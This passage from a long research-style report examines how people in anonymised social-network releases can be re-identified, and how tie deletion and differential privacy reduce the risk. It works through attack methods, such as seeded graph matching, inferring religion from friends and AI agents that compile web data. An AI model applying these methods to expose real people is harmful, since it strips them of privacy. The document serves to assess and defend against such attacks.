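In dense networks, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found a threshold at which the share of people who can be identified jumps from almost nobody to almost everyone. A small improvement in an agent's outside data could be enough to cross that threshold, so an attack's failure in a test last year would be weak evidence that it would fail this year.

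### From possible to practical

These thresholds assume unlimited computing power. The number of ways to pair 10,000 people with 10,000 nodes has more than 35,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. What an agent could do depends on whether a faster method exists.

For sparse random networks, the answer seems to depend on whether s is above or below about 0.58. This threshold is the square root of a constant, about 0.338, that the mathematician Richard Otter found when counting trees, which are networks without loops. Above the threshold, researchers have found algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of the number of people. Massoulié describes proofs that, below it, a broad class of fast methods known as low-degree polynomials cannot match even a fixed share of people. This is strong evidence that no fast method exists below the threshold, though it doesn't rule out every algorithm.

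Until recently, the best method for matching almost everyone in networks too sparse for exact matching had a running time with a proven bound above n⁹, or more than 10³⁶ steps for 10,000 people. In July 2026, *Achieving Almost Exact Recovery in Almost Quadratic Time* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, 2026) reduced this to roughly n², or about 100 million steps, ignoring smaller factors. The new method could still get a small proportion of matches wrong. In November, *Near-Quadratic Error-Free Graph Matching above Otter's Threshold* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, 2026) eliminated the wrong matches and extended the method to networks dense enough for exact matching, at about the same speed.

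To decide whether a node could be Ruth, the November method follows the ties leading away from each of Ruth's contacts and each of the node's contacts for several steps. It then calculates whether a branch from Ruth's contacts and one from the node's look more like copies of the same branch or like two unrelated ones. It accepts the match only if five different contacts of Ruth each have a convincing counterpart. Nadia has four contacts and could never pass this test, so the program would leave her until a later stage, when it uses the matches it has already made as seeds.

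The July method required only three convincing counterparts, which left some errors. The program could accept the wrong node only if the matching branches created several short paths between two different people in the combined network. Three counterparts guarantee at least two such paths, which form one loop, and a few people in a sparse random network do have a short loop nearby. Requiring five removes the remaining errors because there would have to be at least three paths and therefore two overlapping loops, which almost never occur in such a network.

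Real social networks are full of short loops, since every triangle is one. The guarantee against wrong matches therefore doesn't apply to them. The likely errors are mix-ups between people who know each other, which were common in the Twitter experiment.

The hard region below 0.58 also offers less protection than it seems to, because the theory assumes an attacker without seeds. Cullina and Kiyavash mention work on random networks in which, given enough seeds, matches spread from them to everybody. The attack from Flickr to Twitter also relied on seeds, and it worked even though the two sites had few ties in common. An agent might be good at finding seeds, so a data holder can't safely assume that an attacker has none.

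### How real networks differ from random ones

Pedarsani and Grossglauser conjecture that real networks are easier to match than random ones. A random graph is about as uniform as a network can be, whereas real networks have communities, popular members and other distinctive features. The conjecture is plausible for well-connected people, but many real networks also have a lot of people with only one or two ties, who are often twins. On Slashdot, for example, 27% of users are twins, so an attack could identify the best-connected users without coming close to identifying everyone.

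The theory also assumes that each tie goes missing from a copy independently of the others. Pedarsani and Grossglauser tested this on 75 weeks of internal email at EPFL, a Swiss university, by checking whether the appearance of one tie in a given week was related to the appearance of another. They found no significant relationship for 93% of random pairs of ties, but for only 72% of pairs with a person in common and half of chains of three ties. Ties near one another tend to appear and disappear together, so one person may lose most of their ties in a copy while another keeps them all.

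Matching also depends on whether the two copies of the network have the same gaps. If the released emails cover one department thoroughly and the outside data cover another, an algorithm may match the two well-covered departments with each other. Pedarsani and Grossglauser expected matching to be quite sensitive to this. An agent that collects ties from the web will find far more about people who write publicly, and these may not be the people who send the most email.

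The two copies may also cover different people. The basic model assumes they cover the same people, but Cullina and Kiyavash cite research suggesting that partial overlap makes matching only somewhat harder in random networks.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid the random-graph assumption in *Quantification of De-anonymization Risks in Social Networks*. Their analysis works for any network and allows each copy to gain false ties as well as lose real ones. When they ran the attacks of the time on Facebook data, the attacks identified far fewer people than was achievable under their theory. Later methods may have closed some of that gap. Testing a release against a few known attacks therefore gives a data holder a minimum for the risk, but not a maximum.

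### One extra column

The symmetry between A and B is guaranteed only if the file contains nothing but ties. If the file also lists each person's age band, fewer rearrangements leave it unchanged, because swapping two people must now preserve age bands as well as ties. Each new column can split groups of matching people but never merge them.

Even coarse labels can distinguish people whose positions in the graph are identical. Suppose five people share the same structural position, so the graph is 5-anonymous for them, and the file lists each person's age in one of ten equally common bands. The chance that none of the other four shares the target's band is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the file also lists which of 20 equally common towns each person lives in, there are 200 combinations of age and town, and the chance that none of the other four shares the target's combination is 0.995⁴, or 98%. An attacker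 who knows the target's age and town would then usually have a single candidate.

These figures treat the labels as random, which overstates how well an attacker can tell twins apart. People tend to have ties with others like themselves (*homophily*), and twins have all their other contacts in common. Two twins in a workplace network may well be of a similar age and live in the same town. *Diversity, Topology, and the Risk of Node Re-identification in Labeled Social Graphs* (2018) measures how labels affect privacy when their placement follows homophily. It also describes an earlier attack that compares two nodes' attribute lists as well as their structure. The attack measures how much the lists overlap, so it can tolerate a wrong or missing entry.

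Information about the ties can break symmetry too. If a phone file gives the month of each call, and A called C in March while B called C in June, anyone who knows when A made the call can tell A from B. Pedarsani and Grossglauser write that labels, timestamps and the direction of ties can only help an attacker. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to release graphs with formal privacy guarantees, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) also warn that attributes and timing make a release more dangerous.

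An outside fact such as A's birthday doesn't help an attacker if the file contains only ties. But data holders should make sure that the row order doesn't reveal anything else. If the rows are still in the order in which people joined, an attacker who knows that A joined before B can tell them apart. Shuffling the rows, as in the corrected college Facebook files, removes this clue.

### Learning about people without finding them

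The symmetry that hides A's node does nothing to hide A's tie to C, because both candidates have that tie.

An attacker can therefore learn a person's secret even when the person has too many twins for the attacker to tell which node is theirs. Suppose 300 people in a phone file called only one number, all of them called the same clinic, and everyone else in the file has at least two contacts. Each of the 300 has 299 twins, so none of them is unique. The clinic's node is easy to recognise because so many people call it. An attacker who knows that Hanna is in the file and called only one number can infer that she called the clinic.

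Hay and colleagues found this pattern in two computer networks, a record of web traffic at a university and a model of an internet provider's equipment. An attacker who knew how many contacts each of a target's contacts had could single out 11% of the nodes in the first network and 6% in the second. The average node had hundreds of candidate matches in the first and about 80 in the second. But in both networks, as in all the others they tested, the same attacker could infer more than half of the ties with certainty. A data holder who saw only the 6% would have badly underestimated the risk of link disclosure.

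Hidden ties can also be predicted without identifying anyone, as the second-placed team in the Kaggle contest showed. No count of unique people could have set an upper limit on that team's success.

Sensitive labels work in a similar way. If A and B share a diagnosis, an attacker learns the target's diagnosis without knowing which of them is the target. The attacker can also learn something when the candidates' labels differ. Suppose 10% of people in a network have the condition, but three of the target's five candidates do. The attacker's estimate for the target rises from 10% to 60%, although the file is still 5-anonymous. One remedy from work on tables, *ℓ-diversity*, requires each group of candidates to contain at least ℓ different values of the sensitive label. The candidates then can't all have the same label, but the simplest form of the rule would accept this group, which contains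 two values.

### Guessing from friends

An attacker can also estimate a trait that the file doesn't give for the target, or that the target has kept private everywhere, by looking at the people around them. Suppose 20% of a population belongs to a religious minority, and half of an average member's contacts are also members. If members and non-members have equally many ties, one in eight of a non-member's contacts must be a member. Nadia hasn't stated her religion, but three of her four contacts are members. Each contact who is a member multiplies the odds that she is one by 0.5 ÷ 0.125, or 4, and each who isn't multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.57. Her odds before looking at the contacts were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, so the new odds are

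0.25 × 4³ × 0.57 ≈ 9.1,

which is a probability of about 90%.

The calculation treats the contacts as independent evidence, but they aren't. Tom and Priya know each other, and so do Leo and Ruth, so each pair probably has more in common than two strangers would. The attacker could instead count Tom and Priya, who are both members, as one piece of evidence and ignore Leo and Ruth, because only one of them is a member. The estimate would then fall to 50%, which is still two and a half times the share of members in the population.

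Such guesses have worked on real people. The study mentioned earlier, for example, recovered hidden values such as gender and religion from public friendships and group memberships. D'Silva and colleagues warn that graph neural networks have increased the danger, because their ordinary uses, such as sorting nodes into categories or predicting ties, can reveal private information. Guesses work better when ties closely follow the trait, so friends are a much better guide to someone's religion or school than to their blood type.

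The attacker in this example never looked for Nadia's node. The attacker learned from the released graph that members mostly know other members, and could have found Nadia's contacts in a public friend list. Nadia might not even be in the released graph. A uniqueness score measures how many people in the file could be singled out, so it has no bearing on this kind of inference. The inference would take less effort with an agent that gathers friend lists and reads profiles.

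### What a score can promise

A uniqueness score sets a limit only for the kind of knowledge its definition describes. For example, the 12% score for ego networks on Slashdot means that an attacker who knows exactly which of a target's contacts know one another, and nothing more, can single out at most 12% of the people in the file.

The limit no longer holds once the attacker learns something that the definition leaves out, such as the friend count on a contact's profile, a seed two steps away, a second copy of the network or the target's home town. A person attacking by hand might stop at the target's immediate circle because going further was too much work. An agent has less reason to stop there, and the agents in the 2026 studies were good at combining different kinds of information.

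The only limit that holds for all such agents comes from the symmetry of the complete file, with every column included, and it applies only to finding a person's node. This limit might be low enough to be useful in a sparse network with many twin nodes, but it is at least 98% in a network like the adolescent health survey.

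## Where does uniqueness overstate the real risk?

A person's pattern can be unique in a released graph and still lead an attacker to the wrong node. Suppose the attacker has a named copy of the seven-person graph that lacks the tie between C and D. In this copy, D has two contacts, E and F, who don't know each other. F's node is the only one in the released graph that has two contacts who don't know each other. An attacker who looks for an exact match would therefore mistake F's node for D's and have no reason to doubt the result.

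C's only contacts in the copy are A and B, who know each other. In the released graph, only A and B have exactly two contacts who know each other, so the attacker has two candidates for C, and both are wrong.

The uniqueness score for ego networks is still 3/7, but the attacker correctly identifies only F. One missing tie has cut the share of people the attacker can identify from 43% to 14%, and half of the attacker's confident matches are wrong.

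An attacker with the whole copy could notice the problem, because D and F look the same in it and both match the same node. The reverse check in the attack from Flickr to Twitter can catch such conflicts. An attacker who knows only D's own circle could not see the conflict.

Larger circles have so many possible patterns that one containing a mistake will usually fit nobody, so the attacker knows that something is wrong. Circles of two or three contacts allow only six patterns in total, so a wrong pattern will probably fit somebody. It will fit hundreds of people in a large graph, but may fit exactly one in a small graph.

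False matches can also hide the true ones. *End User Licence to Open Government Data* (Elliot, Mackey and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier attempt to link British census records to a sample survey. The attempt re-identified some people, but it also produced so many false matches that an attacker couldn't have told which were right.

### Counting near matches

In May 2026, de Jong and colleagues proposed fuzzy k-anonymity to allow for such errors. It describes each person by two numbers, their degree and the number of triangles they belong to, which is the number of ties among their contacts. A setting φ represents how far off the attacker's numbers might be. Person w counts as a match for person v if

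|deg(v) − deg(w)| ÷ deg(v) ≤ φ and |tri(v) − tri(w)| ÷ tri(v) ≤ φ.

A person is fuzzy k-anonymous if at least k − 1 others match them. With a tolerance φ of 5%, someone with 40 contacts and 200 triangles matches anyone who has 38 to 42 contacts and 190 to 210 triangles.

Matches don't always work in both directions, because the allowed difference, φ, is a percentage of the first person's numbers. If φ is 20%, a person with ten contacts and ten triangles matches a person with eight of each, since two is 20% of ten. The reverse match fails because two is 25% of eight.

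De Jong and colleagues applied the measure to 39 real networks. Most record friendships, messages or collaborations, but a few describe systems such as roads and a power grid. On average, 22% of the previously unique nodes had a match at 1% uncertainty, 64% at 5%, and 82% at 10%. At 5% uncertainty, at least 76% of all nodes in every network had a match. Dense networks such as Reed College's gained many matches, although exact tests rate almost everyone in them as unique.

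The researchers conclude that exact tests may substantially overestimate the risk wherever modest errors are realistic. This seems right for an attacker who compares one person's circle with the released graph. But a data holder shouldn't read the 64% as a 64% reduction in risk.

The uncertainty levels are assumptions. De Jong and colleagues call 5% realistic, but they didn't measure how wrong attackers are, and they ask for research into suitable values for different kinds of network. The attacks described earlier suggest a very wide range, from the nearly identical copies in the Kaggle contest to Flickr and Twitter, which had few ties in common.

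The allowance for error also has no effect for people with few contacts. A difference of one contact counts as a near match only if someone has at least 20 contacts at the 5% setting, or at least ten at 10%. In the seven-person graph, C, D and F would remain unique at both settings, so the fuzzy score would still be 3/7, even though a single missing tie leads the attacker to the wrong node. De Jong and colleagues chose this rule because they considered an attacker more likely to know a small circle exactly. That is reasonable if the attacker is a close friend of the target, but less convincing for a stranger who pieces the circle together from web pages, so the fuzzy score may still be too high for people with few contacts.

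For people with larger circles, it may be too low. In the results for real networks, someone counts as anonymous if they have just one match, even though an attacker would then have an even chance of picking the right person. Suppose 90% of people in a network are unique and the other 10% have one double each. An attacker with exact knowledge who guesses between doubles would expect to identify 95% of people. If 64% of the unique people gain one match each, the same guessing would still identify about 66%. Many people probably have more matches than that. In random networks of 500 nodes, an uncertainty of 10% usually gave most nodes at least seven matches, but de Jong and colleagues report no such figures for the real networks.

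A sensible attacker would also choose the most likely match rather than a random one. If the attacker believes that the target has 41 contacts, a node with 41 is a better guess than one with 39, although the fuzzy measure counts both as equal matches. The attacker may know more than two numbers and have learned, for example, which of the target's contacts know each other. That would be enough to tell Nadia from Omar, who match even at φ = 0.

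The most serious limitation is that the measure covers only direct contacts and considers each person separately. Noise-tolerant attacks combine many weak matches across a network and also use the identities of a person's contacts. Suppose an attacker has already identified some of Nadia's contacts in a network of 20,000 nodes, and a tie to one of these contacts is 100 times as likely for Nadia's node as for any other. If each tie were independent evidence, three such ties would multiply the odds that a node is hers by a million, from about 1 in 20,000 to 50 to 1. The true odds would be lower because friends of friends often know one another, but a few missing ties wouldn't prevent the match.

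De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They describe information from beyond a person's direct contacts as highly revealing and call for fuzzy measures that account for it, and for the way identifying one person can help an attacker identify others. Until such measures exist, a good fuzzy score is evidence of safety only against attackers who look for one person at a time and know little beyond that person's direct contacts.

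### A rough estimate

A simple calculation shows how far an exact attack can fall short of the uniqueness score. Suppose 90% of people in a released graph are unique. The attacker's target has a 30% chance of being in the data. To find the target, the attacker must be right about 50 relations, meaning whether each of 50 pairs of people has a tie, and is right about each with probability 0.98. The chance of being right about all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of correctly identifying the target is then

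0.9 × 0.3 × 0.36 ≈ 10%.

The table shows how the result changes with the attacker's accuracy and with knowledge of who is in the data.

| Chance of being right about each relation | Target has a 30% chance of being in the data | Attacker knows the target is in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 21% | 70% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% |
| 97% | 6% | 20% |
| 95% | 2% | 7% |

A circle with fifty relations is quite small. Someone with nine contacts already has 45, counting the nine ties to the contacts and the 36 pairs among them. People with large circles are the most likely to be unique, but their circles are also the hardest to know exactly. A Reed College student with 39 contacts, for example, has 780 relations and is very likely to be unique. An attacker with a 99.9% chance of being right about each relation would have only a 46% chance of getting them all right.

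Elliot and colleagues describe a similar problem in matching survey records. Each new fact about a person tends to add less identifying information than the one before, because the facts overlap, but it carries just as much risk of a mismatch. Beyond some point, an attacker who requires an exact match does better with fewer facts.

The calculation unrealistically treats everything as independent. If people with large circles are both more likely to be unique and harder to know, the true figure is below 10%. But errors also tend to occur together, which raises the figure. An attacker who has missed the target's change of job may be wrong about all the new colleagues and right about everybody else. If the 50 relations fell into ten groups of five, and the attacker was either right or wrong about each whole group, the chance of knowing them all would be 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and the estimate would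 rise to 22%.

An attacker who allows for errors could do better still. With 50 relations and a 2% error rate, the attacker makes one mistake on average, and three or fewer about 98% of the time, so they could accept the closest node that differs in at most three relations. Fewer people stand out under this looser rule, but if 60% still did, the attacker would identify 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.98, or about 18%, of targets, compared with 10% for exact matching. If the attacker knew that the target was in the data, the figure would be 59%. The 10% is an estimate for one crude method, so a data holder shouldn't treat it as an upper limit.

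AI agents could affect both how accurate an attacker's information is and how sure the attacker can be that a target is in the data. About 3% of the claims in the agent-written dossiers were false. If an agent were wrong about 3% of relations, exact matching would find only 6% of targets, and ties the agent had missed would lower that further. An agent is therefore more useful to an attacker who can tolerate errors. It could also check whether someone is likely to be in the data, for example by using a CV to see whether they attended a particular college. This check is hardly needed for a national register network, which includes almost everyone. But if a file covers a random sample of volunteers, an agent can't find out who took part unless someone has mentioned it.

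### Unique in the file, common outside it

Researchers have also argued about people missing from the data in a dispute over credit card records. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of records for 1.1 million people and reported that four points, each giving the place and time of a purchase, were enough to "uniquely reidentify 90% of individuals".

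In *Assessing data intrusion threats*, Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015) objected that nobody had linked the records to names. The study also hadn't shown that an attacker could reliably learn four of a given customer's purchases. The 1.1 million customers were probably a small part of the country's population, so many people whose purchases were unique in the file may have matched someone outside it. An attacker who didn't know whether the target was a customer of that bank could easily choose the wrong person.

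In a reply published alongside the letter, de Montjoye and Alex Pentland gave the example of a bank that shares its file with a retailer. The retailer could use its loyalty card records to find customers it knows by name and then see all their other purchases. An attacker may also know where somebody banks, and de Montjoye and Pentland argued that assuming otherwise lowers the estimated risk without making anyone in the file safer.

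In *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a comment first published in *Science* in 2016, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) repeated the point about samples and added that even someone unique in the whole population remains unidentified until an attacker links the record to a source with names, such as an electoral roll. They also argued that standard methods could protect such data, and demonstrated this on an artificial version of hospital records for nearly 4 million patients. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that these records bore no resemblance to modern data with many details about each person.

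The critics are right that 90% is not a re-identification rate, but a data holder would be rash to rely on attackers not knowing who is in a file. Elliot and colleagues point out that once anyone can download a dataset, somebody probably knows that a particular person is in it.

An attacker can also estimate how likely a match is to be right. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give two formulas for this. Let n be the size of the population and p the probability that a random person has the target's combination of details. The chance that the target is unique in the population is

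(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

and the chance that a match is right, allowing for doubles, is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ (np).

Suppose a file covers a random 1,000 of a town's 20,000 residents, and the target's details occur in 1 person in 20,000. If the target is in the file, there is a 95% chance that nobody else in it has the same details, but only a 37% chance that nobody else in the town does. A match would be right about 63% of the time.

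Rocher and colleagues applied the formulas to a 1997 case in which Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, date of birth and gender. They estimated that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique and that the match had a 77% chance of being right. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the second figure would have risen to 99.8%.

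In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the researchers built a model that estimates it from the released sample. They trained it on 1% of a population. Of the people it rated as more than 95% likely to be unique, fewer than 7% on average were not. The researchers conclude that leaving people out of a file doesn't give those in it *plausible deniability*, the ability to credibly say that a matching record belongs to someone else. An attacker can concentrate on the matches that the model rates as most reliable.

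This result doesn't apply directly to social networks. The model assumes that the file is a random sample and that each person's record is independent of everyone else's. Records in a graph aren't independent, because each tie appears in the ego networks of both people it connects and of any contact they share. Leaving people out also changes the ego networks of those who remain, whereas removing rows from a table leaves the other rows unchanged. If a data holder releases a random half of a network's members, someone with ten contacts has only a 0.1% chance of keeping all ten. An attacker who knows that person's complete ego network would then almost never find an exact match.

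Releasing only a sample of people protects a graph against exact matching better than it protects a table. This protection is weaker against an attacker who allows for missing ties, because the ties that remain are still correct.

### Does a larger population help?

Doubles become more common as a population grows, so an attack that works in a small test may fail on a larger group. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a model for predicting how quickly this happens. The paper measures an attack by its *correctness*, the share of people it identifies correctly when the attacker guesses at random among equally good matches. For exact matching, correctness equals the number of different patterns divided by the number of people. The seven-person graph contains five different ego networks, so its correctness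 is 5/7, or 71%, although its uniqueness is only 43%. Uniqueness therefore understates the success of an attacker who has exact knowledge and is willing to guess.

Their model has one parameter for the average amount of information in what the attacker knows and another for how the sizes of the groups of matching people are distributed. With both, a researcher can measure an attack on small groups and forecast its success on a large one. For instance, an attack that identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 would identify about 21% among 10,000. Forecasts for populations ten times as large as those measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods.

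According to the model, the version of Creţu and colleagues' phone-record attack that uses only direct contacts works very well in small groups, but its success drops quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition declines far more slowly. By the same method, an estimated 62% of the world's population could be identified from one photograph. The forecast for phone records doesn't cover the much more accurate two-step version of the attack.

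A dataset's size gives less protection with other kinds of data. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a location dataset of 60 million. Their guaranteed minimum is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The study assumes that the attacker's information is correct. *Expanding the attack surface* tested a noise-tolerant attack on location and grocery shopping data, and its accuracy also fell only slowly as the number of people grew.

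Large friendship networks can also have high uniqueness, as the University of Illinois network does. A larger network lowers uniqueness most when people have few contacts, because new members then mostly repeat existing patterns of connection.

Even when the average success rate is low, some people may be easy to find. Rocher and colleagues warn that a correctness of 5% still leaves people identifiable, and that attackers can pick out the unusual records. In a network as large as the Dutch one, 5% would be 860,000 people.

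### Getting the outside data

Uniqueness tests assume that the attacker already has information about the target, but collecting it can be the hardest part. Elliot and colleagues tested this for Britain's Office for National Statistics, which was considering whether to publish survey data then restricted to licensed researchers. The office gave the team the names, addresses and phone numbers of 50 people known to be in its Labour Force Survey. The team spent about three hours searching the web for each person, and longer for the ten who were easiest to find.

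For 41 of the 50 people, the researchers didn't find enough good information to attempt a match. They correctly identified six people, or 12%. With data bought from a marketing company, the number rose to 14, or 28%. Every high-confidence match was correct. But the purchased data contradicted what they had found about two people they had already matched correctly, so they dropped both matches.

In a second survey, the team had only addresses. It made two correct matches at first, and 18 once it used a code in the file for the type of neighbourhood. A test can therefore seem reassuring only because the attacker didn't think to use one column.

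This test used tables, and social networks would probably be harder to attack because the attacker needs to know about ties between people. But much of the work was patient searching and cross-checking, which agents now do with little effort. The 12% success rate from 2016 is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve today.

For many networks, no outside graph exists. Only the phone company has a full record of who called whom, and the Copenhagen students' Bluetooth contacts existed only in the study's own files. Agents can find some ties that leave public traces, such as family relationships and shared workplaces, but they can't look up a phone call that nobody mentioned online. An agent might guess that two people who live together also call each other, but it would miss the calls to a clinic or a secret partner.

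Even when an outside graph exists, it may record a different kind of tie from the released network. An agent can probably reduce this mismatch by using the context of a web page to sort relatives from colleagues, whereas an ordinary crawler only collects links. But an agent can't reproduce a choice that nothing outside the file records, such as the random sampling of workplace ties in the Danish network.

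Age also makes re-identification harder. The accuracy of the two-step phone attack fell by more than half when the outside data came from 20 weeks later, and people can change jobs, partners and cities in the years before a dataset is released. Agents can recover some old ties from records that show dates, such as employment histories, wedding announcements and archived pages. Someone attacking the 2005 college networks could use these to work out who was at a college that year and who has stayed close to whom, but would miss friendships that ended long ago without leaving a public record. The information also loses value with age, although a past illness or relationship can still be sensitive decades later.

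Finally, an attacker who finds the right node may learn nothing new. Someone who matches a complete ego network already knows everything in it, so if the released graph contains only ties, finding the target's node reveals only ties outside that network. Elliot and colleagues make the same point about surveys, where someone might know enough about a respondent to find their record but learn nothing from it.

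AI agents make more information available without the release, so the release may add less to what an attacker knows. But agents can also do more with a node once they have found it, by using it as a seed to identify other nodes or by combining an unremarkable fact in the file with others from the web. If the file includes income, prescriptions or political views, even an attacker who already knew all of the target's connections would learn something new.

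## Which protections reduce the risk, and at what cost?

A data holder who finds these risks too high can alter the graph before releasing it instead of withholding it. The simplest change is to delete some of the ties.

### Deleting ties at random

Romanini and colleagues propose keeping each tie with the same probability, *s*, and deleting the rest. Everybody stays in the graph, but people have fewer contacts, so uniqueness falls. The researchers tested this on eight real networks, lowering *s* in steps from 1 to 0.1. Where almost everyone was initially unique, the first deletions made little difference. Uniqueness then dropped steeply over a narrow range of average degrees and levelled off near its minimum.

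Dense networks therefore have to lose many ties. Reducing the Reed College network's average degree from 39 to 10, the danger threshold in the rule of ten, would mean deleting about three quarters of its ties. The University of Illinois network, with an average degree of 82, would have to lose 88%.

The great advantage of random deletion is that researchers who use the data can correct for it. On average a person keeps a share *s* of their ties, and a triangle survives only if all three of its ties do, which has probability *s*³. So

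original degree ≈ remaining degree ÷ *s*

original number of triangles ≈ remaining triangles ÷ *s*³.

If *s* is 0.5 and 1,000 triangles remain, the original graph had about 8,000. The estimates are more reliable for a whole network than for one person. Someone with 40 contacts would keep 20 on average but could easily keep 17 or 23, which would give estimates of 34 or 46. In the eight networks, errors in degree were small even after heavy deletion, but errors in the triangle counts reached slightly over 20%. A data holder can also delete ties as the data come in, so nobody stores the full network.

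The main drawback of deleting ties is that every remaining tie is true. If an attacker identifies the nodes of a journalist and a source and sees a tie between them, deleting other ties doesn't protect either of them. A missing tie, however, leaves some doubt about whether they know each other. If the attacker thought there was an even chance that they did, and the data holder deleted half of all ties, finding no tie would lower the attacker's estimate only to one in three.

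Random deletion works best against attackers who look for an exact pattern. At *s* = 0.5, the six ties in Nadia's ego network have less than a 2% chance of all surviving. Deletion works much less well against an attacker who matches two whole networks. Suppose the data holder releases half the ties in the earlier random network of 10,000 people, who have an average of 20 ties each, and the attacker has collected 80% of the ties. The two copies still share an average of 8 ties per person. This is just below the threshold for identifying everyone, but only about three people would have no shared ties, so the attacker could in principle identify nearly everybody.

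Data holders should also make the random choice of ties only once. If they give each research team a new random half, an attacker who matches up two of the files will have about three quarters of the ties.

### Choosing which ties to delete

Random deletion needlessly removes many ties from people who already have a match. Before looking for a better method, de Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2024), in *The anonymization problem in social networks*, compared random deletion with adding ties and swapping their ends. In artificial networks of 500 people, deletion usually reduced uniqueness the most, because smaller circles of contacts can form fewer patterns. Adding ties sometimes made more people unique. In a network of scientific collaborations, random deletion also raised uniqueness at first, probably because it broke up groups whose members had all matched one another.

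Their best algorithm, *Unique Affected*, favours ties whose deletion would change the patterns of many unique people. The chance of choosing a tie is proportional to

(number of unique people whose pattern would change) + 1 ÷ (number of ties),

where the second term gives every tie some chance. In the seven-person graph, C, D and F have unique ego networks. Deleting the tie between C and D would change two of these patterns, and so would deleting the one between D and F. Each of the other five ties would change only one. The algorithm therefore chooses the tie between C and D with a probability of 21%, compared with 14% for a purely random choice.

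GREEDY, a newer algorithm that de Jong and colleagues introduced with fuzzy k-anonymity, calculates how many people would have a match after each possible deletion of a tie. It then deletes the ties that would increase this number the most, and repeats the process until everyone has a match or it reaches its limit on deletions. If two ties would produce the same increase, it deletes the one with more unique people at its ends.

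In the seven-person graph, GREEDY would delete the tie between C and D. A, B and C would then form a separate triangle and all match. D and F would each have two contacts who don't know each other, and E and G would each have one contact. This single deletion would cut uniqueness from 43% to zero. The protection here is better than the score suggests, because everyone would share an identical position in the whole graph with at least one other person. Even an attacker with a named copy of the original graph couldn't tell D's node from F's.

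But the graph is now in two pieces. C used to lie on the shortest path between eight pairs of people and now lies on none. A researcher studying how a rumour spreads would conclude that it could never get from A to G.

Results are rarely this clean in large networks. When up to 5% of the ties could be deleted, Unique Affected gave a match to 4.8 times as many unique people as random deletion did, on average. The median ratio was about 2.5, and one network with a ratio of 44 raised the average. In three college Facebook networks, where most people are unique, the ratio was only 1.0 to 1.4. Giving everyone a match in such networks can require deleting most of the ties.

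### Why GREEDY's results look so good

GREEDY did better than Unique Affected, but it is slow, so the researchers report results only for the 12 real networks on which it finished within three hours. Against an attacker with exact knowledge, a 5% budget raised the number of people with a match by 12% on average. The largest gain was 30%, in the Copenhagen students' Facebook network. When the researchers assumed that the attacker's numbers could be off by 10%, at least 99% of people had a match after the deletions.

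Much of the second result comes from the assumption that attackers' numbers are uncertain by 10%. At that level of uncertainty, more than 88% of people in the full set of 39 networks had a match before any ties were deleted. Many of them would be unique again if an attacker knew the exact numbers. A data holder who reports the 99% figure should therefore also report the 10% assumption and explain why attackers are likely to be that uncertain.

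The scores also don't capture one benefit of deletion, which is that an attacker's knowledge of people's real ties may no longer match the released graph. They compare people within the altered graph, as though the attacker knew the altered patterns. If a data holder deletes 5% of ties at random, an ego network with 25 ties has only a 28% chance of surviving intact. De Jong and colleagues suggest studying how much uncertainty deletion creates. It probably doesn't create enough to stop attacks that tolerate noise. Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a third of the ties from both copies, and their matches still spread.

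Deleting ties harms some kinds of research more than others. In a typical network, deleting 5% of ties had little effect on the average distance between people, the size of the largest connected group, or the communities that an algorithm found. Clustering was harder to preserve, and so was *betweenness centrality*, which measures how many shortest paths run through a person. At the 10% setting, more than 5 of the 100 most central people typically dropped out of the top 100 under every algorithm, including random deletion. This matters for research that aims to find the people whose vaccination would best slow an epidemic.

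Researchers also can't correct for targeted deletions by dividing by 0.95. The algorithms concentrate on people with unusual patterns, who often have many contacts, so these people lose more than their share of ties.

### Differential privacy

Deletion protects people against attackers with particular kinds of knowledge. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much the release itself can reveal about one tie or one person. The data holder uses a random procedure, so the same graph could produce many different outputs. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring graphs G and G′ and any set of outputs Y,

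P(A(G) is in Y) ≤ e^ε × P(A(G′) is in Y).

In the *edge* version, neighbouring graphs contain the same people and differ by one tie. In the *node* version, they differ by one person and all of that person's ties. A smaller ε, called the *privacy budget*, gives stronger privacy. Many methods use a weaker form that adds a small term δ, often 0.00001, to the right-hand side, so the guarantee can fail with about that probability.

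Suppose a data holder wants to publish the number of ties in the seven-person graph but keep the tie between D and F secret. An attacker who knows the other six ties would learn from the exact count, 7, that this tie exists. The data holder therefore adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the likelihood of an error of size x is proportional to e^(−εx). Adding or removing one tie changes the count by one, so this noise satisfies the edge version.

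If ε is 1, a published figure of 7.4 is e¹, or 2.7, times as likely if the secret tie exists as if it doesn't, because 7.4 is 0.4 away from the true count with the tie (7) and 1.4 away from the count without it (6). An attacker who had thought the chances were even would now be 73% sure that the tie exists. No other published figure could make the attacker surer than that.

| Privacy budget ε | Largest change in the odds | An attacker who was 50% sure can become | An attacker who was 1% sure can become |
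|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% sure | 1.1% sure |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% sure | 2.7% sure |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% sure | 17% sure |
| 9 | 8,100 times | 99.99% sure | 99% sure |

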